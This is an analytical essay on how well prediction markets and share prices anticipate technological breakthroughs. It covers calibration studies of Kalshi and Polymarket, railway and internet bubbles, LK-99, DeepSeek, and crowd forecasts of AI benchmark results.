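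In recent decades US companies have returned more money to shareholders by buying back shares. Dividends have therefore become a poorer measure of what shareholders receive, which can break rules that use them to forecast returns. In the 1990s, when share prices were very high relative to dividends and earnings, regressions forecast extremely low returns, which did not arrive until the early 2000s. The regressions' failure in the meantime was the failure of a fixed formula, so it doesn't show whether traders had understood what was changing in the economy.

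Campbell himself had distrusted those forecasts. In a 2001 paper that Campbell and Thompson quote, he and Robert Shiller wrote that "we cannot trust a linear regression line" at such extreme values. The line was unreliable because prices had moved far outside the range in which anyone had observed the relationship. A rule that forecasts growth from a share price or a bond yield has the same weakness, and a paradigm shift is likely to push prices outside the range of the data behind the rule.

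## How accurate prediction markets are by subject, horizon and trading volume

Kalshi and Polymarket have now settled hundreds of thousands of event contracts, but most of the money goes to sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) looked for markets whose forecasts could help people other than gamblers make decisions. Its author started with about 194,000 markets, including all those on the two exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed subjects such as sport, crypto and entertainment, and then used AI tools to pick out the useful markets. That left 6,797, of which 5,703 had settled.

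The author runs FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, and so has a commercial interest in finding that the exchanges perform poorly. The article ends by predicting that people will come to prefer asking an AI model. FutureSearch's own tools also did the sorting, and the author adjusted the criteria until the categories looked right, which makes the selection hard for others to repeat.

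Asterisk compared prices with outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, using the Brier score and a measure of calibration. By both measures, the useful markets became more accurate until early 2025. They have become slightly less accurate since, but the change is not statistically significant. The median trading volume of a useful market also fell, from $81,000 around the 2024 US election to $42,000 in early 2026. Because the questions change from month to month, the flat accuracy scores could also mean that traders improved while the questions got harder.

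### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

In Asterisk's data, markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. Among shorter markets, there was no significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy. The author suggests that the biggest short markets may attract less informed traders, or that a few people may be placing most of the money.

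Other studies give little reason to expect trading volume to have a strong effect on accuracy. Page and Clemen found that neither the total volume of an Intrade market nor the size of its trades had a significant effect on calibration. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) divided Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume. The least traded group had the most biased prices, but prices did not improve steadily across the other four. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets took place at less accurate prices than small ones, although the pattern was not clear on Polymarket.

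People also know a market's total volume only after it has closed. Trading may increase in the last week because the outcome has become newsworthy, but that doesn't make the price from three months earlier more reliable. Even if the result for long markets is right, it may reflect the subjects that attract heavy trading, which tend to have plenty of public information.

### Why cheap contracts lose money

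The best-known error in betting prices is the favourite-longshot bias: unlikely outcomes (long shots) happen less often than their prices imply, and likely ones (favourites) more often. Bürgi and colleagues looked for it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed by April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. Prices were a good guide to outcomes overall, but people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

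Bettors can lose a large share of their money on contracts whose prices are only slightly wrong. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price is only two percentage points too high. The regression that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all their prices implies that Yes contracts at 10 cents win about 8.6% of the time and those at 90 cents about 91.3%, so these prices can be read as approximate probabilities.

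Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In this model, traders who accept offers hold more extreme beliefs than those who post them. Consistent with this, traders who accepted offers on Kalshi lost about 31% on average, compared with 10% for those who posted them.

Whether long shots lose money at all can depend on how researchers count them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. They calculated the average return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways:

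| What counts equally | Average return on long shots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped together | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An election with thirty candidates has thirty contracts, so it counts thirty times in the first row and once in the third. Long shots did worse in events with many contracts, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two rows. None of the three methods is wrong, but a claim that Polymarket's long shots are overpriced means little without the method used to test it.

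### Politics, weather and technology

Le measured how calibration differs between subjects, using 353 million trades on the two exchanges. For each subject and each length of time before settlement, Le estimated a slope, b, which corrects the price p as follows:

corrected odds = (p / (1 − p))^b

The full formula also has a constant, for markets where Yes or No happens more often than the price implies at every price. If b is 1, the price needs no correction. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, as in the favourite-longshot bias, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope (b) of 1.83 about a week before settlement, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%.

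The table shows some of the slopes for Kalshi. The last column applies the formula to a contract priced at 10 cents when settlement is more than a month away.

| Subject | Slope 12 to 24 hours ahead | Slope 2 to 7 days ahead | Slope more than a month ahead | Corrected probability at 10¢, more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2% |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2% |
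| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 5% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 5% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 7% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 11% |

A 10-cent price could therefore correspond to a probability anywhere from 2% to 11%, depending on the subject. Le estimates that about half of the differences between slopes come from measurement error, but political prices were clearly too close to 50% on both exchanges. On Kalshi, the average gap between prices and how often events happened was about 12 percentage points in politics and at most about two in any other subject.

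Bürgi and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that politics had one of the smallest biases. The two studies cover different periods, and Bürgi and colleagues used only the last ten days of trading. Le also gave more weight to large trades, which were the least accurate in politics, while Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day.

Neither study has a category for science or technology. Le put technology launches in a large miscellaneous group on Polymarket, together with celebrity events and internet memes, and did not analyse it. The closest to a direct test is the Tech category in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, which had 3,656 settled contracts but only about 1% of the money spent on the exchange. Long shots in this category lost 20.7% when contracts were weighted equally and 18.9% when they were weighted by dollars spent, though the second figure is not statistically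 significant. Favourites gained about 0.8% under either weighting. A 5-cent contract that loses 20% on average wins 4% of the time, so technology seems to have a moderate form of the usual bias.

That result may not apply to technological breaks. The category is not limited to breakthroughs, and its contracts are not independent, since there were about four for every event. Nearly a tenth of the money in the category also went to contracts that had not settled by March 2026. The study's return calculations had to omit these contracts, which probably include many of those on distant events.

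A few market forecasts about science have been compared with expert opinion. In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported that Polymarket traders gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, close to the 28% calculated by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. Traders also gave a 16% chance that a quantum computer would break a Bitcoin key by the end of 2027, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought was probably too optimistic. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, they put the chance of a declared pandemic that year at 19%, then lowered it to 5% as the shock wore off. An infectious-disease researcher called the chance "very, very low".

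The market and the expert agreed most closely on temperature, which has a long record and new data every month. The other two prices look too high for long shots, but experts can be wrong too, and three examples are too few to establish a pattern.

### Distant events and changing samples

Page and Clemen's study of 1,787 Intrade markets is the classic evidence on distant events. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and nearly all lasted more than a month. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In politics the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, and this bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained, as expected from the argument about locked-up capital.

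Newer data are mostly consistent with this. Le's average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month before. The cause is less certain, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots lost just as much in events where traders can share collateral between contracts and so tie up less cash. According to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), calibration in sports markets does not change steadily in one direction as settlement approaches, which broader averages don't show.

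Comparisons of this kind are easy to misread because some markets open a week before settlement were not yet open at 90 days. Suppose 75 short markets have a Brier score of 0.20 a week before settlement, and 25 long ones, perhaps on easier questions, have a score of 0.10 both at 90 days and at a week. The average is 0.10 at 90 days and 0.175 at a week, so prices seem to become less accurate as the outcome approaches, although no market's score has changed.

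Page and Clemen's data have this problem. Outside sport and politics, none of their markets lasted longer than 107 days, so almost all prices from more than 100 days ahead came from those two subjects, and politics had the strongest bias. When they controlled for subject in a regression, the time remaining still mattered. Le found a similar effect in politics. Prices between one and three hours before settlement looked slightly too extreme, unlike those at every other horizon, but 63% of the trades in that window were on contracts about the Trump administration. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that an average over all prices can hide opposite movements among long shots and favourites.

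Following the same markets over time avoids this problem. Bürgi and colleagues did this for contracts with a price on each of the last ten days. The average error fell every day and dropped steeply on the last. This is good evidence that prices become more accurate as the outcome approaches, but it covers only ten days.

### Testing a correction on later markets

If a study shows that 20-cent contracts won 15% of the time, that 15% is an in-sample figure. The correction of reading a new 20-cent price as a 15% chance needs a test on other markets.

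Page and Clemen tested two trading rules out of sample. They divided their markets by opening date and used the earlier half to find the prices at which buying or selling would have been profitable. This gave them a detailed rule, which was to buy between 8 and 10 cents or above 61 cents and sell at any other price. The second, simpler rule was to buy above 50 cents and sell below. On the later half, the detailed rule returned 5.25% and the simple one 9.55%. The bias had persisted, but the details of the first rule were probably noise. The profits were modest for money that might be locked up for months. A trader with a discount rate of 15% a year would have gained nothing from the detailed rule, and one with a rate of 25% would have gained nothing from the simple one.

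Corrections can also go out of date. The lines that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to each year's prices on Kalshi imply the following win rates:

| Price of Yes | Win rate in 2024 | Win rate in January to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¢ | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 90¢ | 92.5% | 90.0% |

Based on 2024 results, a reader might have lowered 10-cent prices slightly and added 2.5 points to 90-cent prices. In 2025, the first correction would have worked well, but the second would have made the forecasts worse. The 2025 figures are imprecise, but Kalshi had just begun to take bets on sport, and an old correction may well fail when people start trading different things.

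To deal with both problems, a sound test should follow the same markets across every horizon under comparison. It should estimate the correction using only markets that had settled by a certain date, then check whether the correction lowers the Brier score of markets that opened after that date. Page and Clemen came close to this separation, but they divided the markets by opening date, so some in the earlier half must have settled after trading had begun in the later half. The rules for grouping and weighting contracts should also be fixed in advance, given how much they affected the results on Polymarket.

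Measuring the horizon back from settlement can also introduce hindsight. A contract on whether something will happen by 2030 may pay out as soon as it happens, for example in 2027. Scoring prices from 90 days before settlement then relies on a date that forecasters didn't know at the time. Measuring from the day the market opened avoids this.

### The Omicron contract

These tests all depend on later markets resembling earlier ones. In its first year, Kalshi listed weekly contracts on vaccinations and COVID-19 cases, each of which drew about $8,000 in trading. One would pay out if cases in Germany were above 35,000 for the week ending 28 December 2021. According to Asterisk, its price was 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled as Yes.

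In a routine series like this, traders can do well for months by projecting recent case numbers forward. A new variant can make that method fail before the total shows anything unusual. Suppose a country has 20,000 daily cases of an old variant, falling by 15% a week, and 200 of a new one that doubles every three days:

| Weeks later | Old variant | New variant | Total | New variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
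| 0 | 20,000 | 200 | 20,200 | 1% |
| 1 | 17,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 6% |
| 2 | 14,500 | 5,100 | 19,500 | 26% |
| 3 | 12,300 | 25,600 | 37,900 | 68% |

After two weeks the total is still lower than at the start, but a week later it has nearly doubled. A trader who looked only at totals would have had good reason to price a rise above 35,000 at 3%, and the method's record over the previous year would have supported that price. Like the investors in Hong and colleagues' model, this trader has a reasonable theory that leaves out the variable that has begun to matter, in this case the new variant's share. Following that share would have allowed the trader to see the change coming.

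It is not clear that Kalshi's traders made this mistake. Asterisk does not give the case numbers or the date of the 3% price. The traders may have had no public evidence to act on if the price dates from before 26 November 2021, when the World Health Organization named Omicron a variant of concern. A price from mid-December is much harder to defend, because by then they had been reading about the variant for weeks. Germany also had a large wave of the earlier Delta variant that winter, so Omicron may not have been why cases were above the threshold.

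Even if the story is accurate, one such case proves little. If Kalshi had listed 100 independent contracts, each fairly priced at 3%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one settled as Yes, and someone looking for misses afterwards would find it. A proper test would use every contract in the series, including those that traders correctly priced low, and check how quickly prices rose once news of the variant was out. The market was also so small that a better-informed trader had little to gain by correcting the price.

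### From familiar questions to rare ones

Le tested whether calibration in some subjects predicts calibration in another. A formula based on subject, horizon and trade size explained 87% of the variation in calibration slopes on the data used to fit it. When Le left out one combination of the three at a time and predicted it from the others, the figure was still 72%. When Le left out a whole subject, the predictions were poor. A correction for technology contracts therefore can't be worked out from politics and sport contracts, however many of them have settled.

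The direction of the bias is more consistent across subjects than its size. On Polymarket, with each contract weighted equally, long shots lost money in six of the seven categories, all except sport. If nothing else is known about a cheap technology contract, it is reasonable to suspect that it is slightly overpriced too.

This may still be wrong for technological breaks, because they make up a small part of any average. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at 5 cents and 40 of them win. Long shots are then overpriced on average, since only 4% won. But if ten of those contracts were on technological breaks and two of the ten won, the price for breaks was four times too low, and lowering it to 4% would have made the forecasts for breaks worse. Ten contracts are also too few to be confident that breaks were underpriced, because two or more would win about 9% of the time even if 5% was the right price.

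More data will not solve this soon, because telling a true probability of 4% from one of 5% with reasonable reliability takes about 3,500 independent contracts. Kalshi can settle that many weather contracts quickly, but AI Impacts found only ten robust cases of large discontinuities in the history of technology. A good record on familiar questions is a reason to take an exchange's prices seriously, but it cannot show whether a price of 5% on a particular discontinuity should have been 1% or 20%.

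## Whether share prices rose before breakthroughs or after them

Few event contracts have covered a real technological breakthrough, but people have traded shares during several breakthroughs. For each one, we can compare when the relevant information became public with when prices moved. If prices moved first, investors anticipated the change. If prices moved within a few days of the information, investors reacted promptly, and if prices took longer, they reacted late. Because a share price depends on profits, investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for the companies that sell it.

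### How often technologies break from their trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to book production. It found 39 jumps, in 15 of the trends, that were each worth a century or more of earlier progress. The researchers then kept only the jumps where they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show a real departure from it. This left 14 jumps in 12 trends, all from the ten events mentioned earlier.

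The average trend had about 0.001 of these large, robust discontinuities a year, so someone who followed 100 such trends would expect one about every ten years. This rate is probably too high, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumes that a third of them would survive closer study. That implies a large, robust discontinuity in 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends, and the author suspects that even 8% is too high.

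The list is of little use for testing whether share prices rose before breakthroughs or after them. Some of its largest jumps, such as the early Egyptian pyramids and Columbus's second voyage, came before stock markets existed. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but a government built them in secret.

Some important changes are also missing from it. AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and changed how researchers approached the problem. It did not count as a discontinuity of even ten years' progress, although there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. Studies of share prices therefore usually start with technologies that changed the economy, such as railways and the internet.

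### How a rational market could produce a bubble

Shares in companies with a new technology often rise steeply and then collapse. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an alternative to the common explanation that investors were irrational.

In their model, a new technology would change the economy's average productivity by an unknown amount, which is as likely to be negative as positive. A few small companies start using it, and investors learn from their results. Large-scale adoption is expensive and irreversible, so it happens only if the estimated gain is big enough.

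Good results raise the profits that investors expect from a technology, which pushes the share price up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology, which makes the shares riskier to hold. While the technology is little used, its failure would hardly affect an investor with many other assets. Once every company relies on it, a disappointment would hurt all of those assets at once, so investors demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits.

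Investors who expect a company to pay $100 in ten years and want a return of 5% a year will pay $61 for it today. If good news raises the expected payment to $120 but greater risk raises the required return to 8%, they will pay only $56. The price falls even though the technology is doing better than expected.

In the model, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger shortly before adoption, so the price rises and then falls. This pattern is visible only in hindsight, because historians study the few technologies that succeeded, and investors at the time didn't know which ones those would be. With the model's baseline figures and a decision on adoption after eight years, a new technology has only about a 2% chance of large-scale adoption. Investors never expected the price to fall, and on average they earned a fair return for the risk.

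### American railways and internet shares

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on internet shares, using the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, and on American railway shares before the Civil War. They focused on beta, which measures how much a share tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%. If a technology's risk is becoming economy-wide, the beta of its shares should rise.

| Measure | American railways | Internet shares (NASDAQ) |
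|---|---|---|
| Beta | From about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Fall in price | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 | About 75%, March 2000 to October 2002 |
| Fall in the rest of the market | 34% | Much smaller |
| Large-scale adoption, according to the model | About 1857 | 2002 |

Investors seem to have expected railways to spread. In 1846 they paid about 25 times annual dividends for railway shares and 14 times for other shares. The United States then had less than a third of the railway mileage it would have in 1860, and boats still carried most of the country's freight. However, steam trains had been running regular services since 1830, so investors were anticipating the spread of an existing technology, which is easier than anticipating an invention.

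Pástor and Veronesi call the railway study an "out-of-sample" analysis because other episodes had inspired the model, but the test is weaker than that term suggests. Historical evidence places widespread adoption in the late 1850s, and they chose 1857 partly because prices and betas fit that year, so the match in timing is not independent evidence. The data are also thin, with returns for no more than five railway shares in any month before 1848. There was also a banking panic in 1857, although share prices had started to fall before it.

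Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, raise a more basic objection. They show that the baseline model produces a bubble only if the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a fixed date. If the estimated gain is just below the threshold as that date approaches, a little good news can make immediate adoption likely when people had expected the technology never to be adopted. Risk then increases suddenly and the price collapses. If adoption can happen at any time, good news only brings it a little closer, so risk builds up gradually and the price keeps rising.

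Pástor and Veronesi had also solved the version with flexible timing and described its behaviour as very similar. But for that version they reported the share price relative to companies' book value, a ratio that can fall while the price rises if book value grows faster. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main assumptions and found no bubble in any of them when timing was flexible. They found one only when they used values they consider implausible.

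They also checked whether greater risk could explain the internet crash. If it did, prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, but the profitability of the most highly priced NASDAQ companies fell sharply along with their shares. A simpler explanation is that investors were right to expect the internet to spread but overestimated what these companies would earn from it. The NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had lost the whole gain by October 2002, just before growth in American productivity accelerated, so the crash did not mean that the technology had failed.

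### The British Railway Mania

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that British railway investors in the 1840s made a plain mistake. Parliament had to authorise each new line, so the mileage it approved shows how enthusiasm grew: 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. In 1847 investors spent about £44 million on railways, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

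Odlyzko's main evidence is that trustworthy figures on transport demand were available, and they showed there would be too little traffic to produce the revenue investors expected. Investors ignored these figures for several years, until the lines opened. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway had once risen from £50 to £120, but by late 1849 they were worth £20.

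A smaller railway boom in the mid-1830s had encouraged the mistake. It had also ended in a crash, but several years later the lines begun during that boom were doing well, and people decided that the crash had been premature. Investors in the 1840s therefore had a recent example of optimists being right, but it was only one case, and conditions had changed since then.

Some economists dispute Odlyzko's account that investors were irrational. In later statistical work, they found that dividends, growth and risk can explain railway share prices throughout the period. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because prices can follow current dividends closely even when investors overlook evidence that future dividends will be lower.

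If Odlyzko is right, share prices reacted years late to the demand figures. Investors may still have been right about the technology, since railways transformed Britain even though they disappointed many of the people who paid for them.

### Old companies' shares before the computer boom

In the cases so far, investors bought shares in the new technology. They can also anticipate a change by selling shares in the companies it will harm.

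Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, use this idea to explain the crash of 1973 and 1974 as a result of good news about technology. US shares were worth more than the country's annual output in 1972. By 1974 they were worth 45% of output, and they stayed near that level for a decade before climbing to more than 200% by 2000. They argue that investors had foreseen the computer revolution by early 1973 and expected established companies to resist it, so those companies' shares fell at once. The companies that would benefit were still private or didn't exist yet, so their prospects added nothing to the market's value.

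According to Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and affordable personal computers appeared within two years. Microsoft first sold shares to the public in 1986. If the explanation is right, investors anticipated the boom by more than a decade.

Some of the evidence fits. Share prices fell most in 1973 and 1974 in the industries that used information technology most heavily. Between 1974 and 1982, shares in small companies did nearly four times as well as those of the large companies in the S&P 500 index, as we would expect if large companies were slower to adapt. Jovanovic also points out that industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, the oil shock of 1973.

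Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, tested the argument with a model of the whole economy. In the model, good news about computers could make share prices fall as far as they did, but it also led to a strong economic expansion during a period when the American economy actually stagnated. This is a serious problem for the claim that good news alone caused the crash, though computers may still have been one of several causes.

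The theory has also had a small test on new data. In June 2000, Jovanovic wrote that the prosperity of the time should continue until the next major technology arrived, which would be around 2040 if history repeated itself. The NASDAQ had peaked three months earlier. Jovanovic also predicted in the same article that the internet companies that survived would more than make up for the ones that failed, and that forecast has held up better. It was based on the companies that joined the stock market in the 1920s, during the spread of electricity and cars. Despite the crash of 1929 and the Depression, those companies were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998.

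Even if investors foresaw computers in 1973, the market lost more than half its value, which looked like a forecast of economic trouble. As with the lithium shares, the price could have helped only someone who already had an idea of what to look for.

### Cold fusion and LK-99

Prices can also rise for breakthroughs that never happen. On 23 March 1989, Fleischmann and Pons announced a cold-fusion experiment that used palladium electrodes. Palladium would have been in great demand if the result had been real, and its price rose over the following weeks, then fell back as other laboratories failed to reproduce the result. By November, a panel advising the US Department of Energy had concluded that the evidence was not convincing.

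On 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted papers claiming that a compound called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Shares in Korean companies that investors associated with superconductors rose sharply, and event contracts on whether anyone would replicate the result also rose. Prices fell as negative results came in, and by mid-August several research groups had traced the most striking effects to impurities.

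In both cases, people reacted promptly to a public claim that was false. The reaction may still have been reasonable. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and would be worth $300 if an announced discovery were real. If the discovery has a 10% chance of being real, the shares should rise to $120. Over ten such announcements, the price would fall back to $100 nine times and go to $300 once, for an average of $120. The rise to $120 would therefore be fair each time, even though most of the rises would look like mistakes afterwards.

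Traders also had some reason to take LK-99 seriously, because progress in superconductors had jumped ahead of its trend before. According to AI Impacts, a new material in 1987 raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers had announced another unexpected material in 1986.

Two failed claims are too few to show whether traders overreacted, because that depends on how likely the claims were to be true when the traders bought. Event contracts make the question easier to study than share prices do. A rise in a Korean company's shares also depended on how much the company would profit from a real superconductor, and some buyers may have hoped only to sell to someone more excited. Palladium prices were similarly hard to interpret because nobody knew how much of the metal a working fusion industry would use.

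### AI shares since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gutierrez and Ready followed a group of AI shares from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that they rose much faster than the rest of the market. The companies' profitability rose at the same time, both as forecast by analysts and as reported. This looks more like a reaction to improving business than early anticipation, in which prices would have risen well before analysts raised their forecasts.

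Gutierrez and Ready's choice of shares introduces some hindsight. They used the companies that the five largest AI investment funds held in January 2026, and a company was more likely to be in such a fund by then if it had done well out of AI. An investor in October 2022 could not have used that list. Gutierrez and Ready report similar results with other groups of shares, but any group chosen after the boom can have the same problem.

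A three-year rise also can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because interest rates, chip sales and many later AI models affected prices over the same period. A better test would check whether share prices moved differently in the days just after the release at companies where a language model could do more of the employees' work. Even a clear difference would show only that investors reacted quickly to ChatGPT. OpenAI had published its research on GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, so much of the technical information was more than two years old.

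The reaction to DeepSeek is easier to date. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, with a report that put the computing cost of the final training run at less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell 17% on 27 January, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion.

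Investors seem to have reacted late to the technical information. US markets had been open for four days since R1's release, and the cost figure for V3 had been public for a month. Investors may have been responding to newer information, since DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. But the app's popularity was little evidence of how many chips it takes to train a model, which was the main worry about Nvidia.

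It is also unclear whether the price should have fallen. Cheaper training could reduce demand for chips, or increase it by making AI affordable for more uses. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer of 2025. Other news arrived in between, so the recovery does not prove that the fall was a mistake, but it makes it hard to treat 27 January as the day investors finally understood what DeepSeek had done.

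In 2026, shares in software companies fell after AI companies released products that could do some of the work customers had been paying for software to do. This resembles Hobijn and Jovanovic's account of 1973, in which established companies lost value before the new technology had earned much. Investors reacted promptly to the products, but whether they were right to expect damage to the software business depends on software companies' sales over several years. They may be replacing one simple model with another, as analysts did with Amazon.

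### Why famous cases give a biased count

The table compares the dates in the main cases. Several of the judgements depend on which piece of public information we treat as decisive.

| Case | Public information | Price move | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American railways | Regular steam services from 1830 | High prices relative to dividends in 1846 | Anticipated widespread use, but not the invention |
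| British railways | Figures on demand, available during the boom | Shares fell from the mid-1840s to 1849 | Late, if Odlyzko is right |
| Computers | Intel's second chip, by late 1972 | Old companies' shares fell in 1973–74 | Possible anticipation, but the cause is disputed |
| Internet | Already in commercial use by 1996 | NASDAQ quadrupled from 1996 to March 2000 | Anticipated widespread use, but overestimated profits |
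| Cold fusion | Announcement on 23 March 1989 | Palladium rose over the following weeks | Prompt reaction to a false claim |
| LK-99 | Papers posted on 22 July 2023 | Korean shares rose in the following days and weeks | Prompt reaction to a false claim |
| DeepSeek | V3 on 26 December 2024, R1 on 20 January 2025 | Nvidia fell on 27 January 2025 | Late reaction to the technical information |
| Software companies | AI product releases in 2026 | Shares fell after the releases | Prompt, but too early to say whether it was right |

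Railways, computers, the internet and the lithium bomb are famous because they succeeded, so the proportion of rows in which share prices rose first does not show how often share prices anticipate technological change. Suppose investors consider 100 new technologies, of which five succeed, and share prices double early on in four of the five successes and ten of the 95 failures. A historian who studies only the successes will find that prices doubled early in 80% of cases. Someone who watched for doubling prices at the time would have seen 14 of them, only four of which led to a success.

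Other cases are famous because of the price move. People remember DeepSeek partly because Nvidia lost so much value in a day. AI companies have released many other models without noticeably affecting share prices. The table omits those releases, so it can't show how often markets fail to react. Studies of bond yields around AI model releases reduce this problem by listing the releases first and then checking what happened to yields.

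Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2026), in *New Technology Sectoral Disruptions*, come closer to a fair sample for shares. They used a computer model to compare the wording of patents and find periods when the patents of several related industries suddenly changed in the same direction. This let them identify many disruptions over 70 years without first knowing which technologies would become famous. They checked their measure against 37 patents that earlier researchers had classed as breakthroughs. In the surrounding industries, it was roughly flat for the five years before each patent, then rose to a peak in the third year after it.

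One study found that share prices mostly reacted late. In data from 1988 onwards, small companies in disrupted industries began to earn unusually high returns about two months after the necessary patents were public, and the effect was strongest after 18 to 32 months. A small company whose industry was one standard deviation more disrupted than average earned about 2.6% a year more than its other characteristics would predict. Company insiders did not buy more shares than before until about a year had passed, and analysts underestimated earnings for much of the three years after the disruption.

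A longer dataset, which began in 1951 and used cruder industry categories, showed modest signs that investors noticed earlier. Returns were already somewhat higher around the time the disruption became measurable, but the effect more than doubled over the next 16 months.

This is the best evidence here that investors are usually late, because it doesn't depend on a few well-known stories. But it has the weakness that Martin and Nagel warned about in tests of old share prices. The patents were public, but spotting the pattern required nearly 100 gigabytes of data, as well as language models that nobody had for most of the period. Caskurlu and colleagues got similar results with a simpler model trained only on earlier patents. This addresses the worry that later information had leaked into the measure, but an investor in 1960 still could not have run the analysis.

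Most of these disruptions were also much smaller than a paradigm shift. The measure detects industries whose patents are converging, which happens often, so the results may not apply to the rare cases in which a whole field changes. The delay may not last, because investors can now analyse patents with language models themselves. If they act on the findings, prices should move sooner, as they did for many of the return predictors McLean and Pontiff studied.

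## Forecasts of AI milestones compared with the results

Forecasts of AI milestones are easier to judge than share prices because most specify a test and a date. However, nearly all are crowd forecasts or play-money prices. The main milestone people have bet real money on is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Before and after the jump on MATH

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a crowd forecast from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants estimated the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one language model, Google's Minerva, which was trained on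 mathematical text.

The forecasters expected a gain of 5.7 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 43 points would have taken about seven and a half years. They were also too confident, since the result was in the far upper tail of their range.

Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, when Minerva's score was public. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, reached 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's range included the MATH result, but its median forecast for MMLU that July was only 72.5%, and the MMLU result was far above its range.

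Steinhardt had also written down why he expected scores to rise. Most of his reasons proved correct, although he forgot that developers would train new models on more data. Being mostly right about the reasons makes his success more convincing, but it still rests on two results.

A participant on Hypermind later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Such knowledge cannot improve a forecast if the people who have it do not take part.

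### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to look further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects in question and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. The results are crowd forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

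| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

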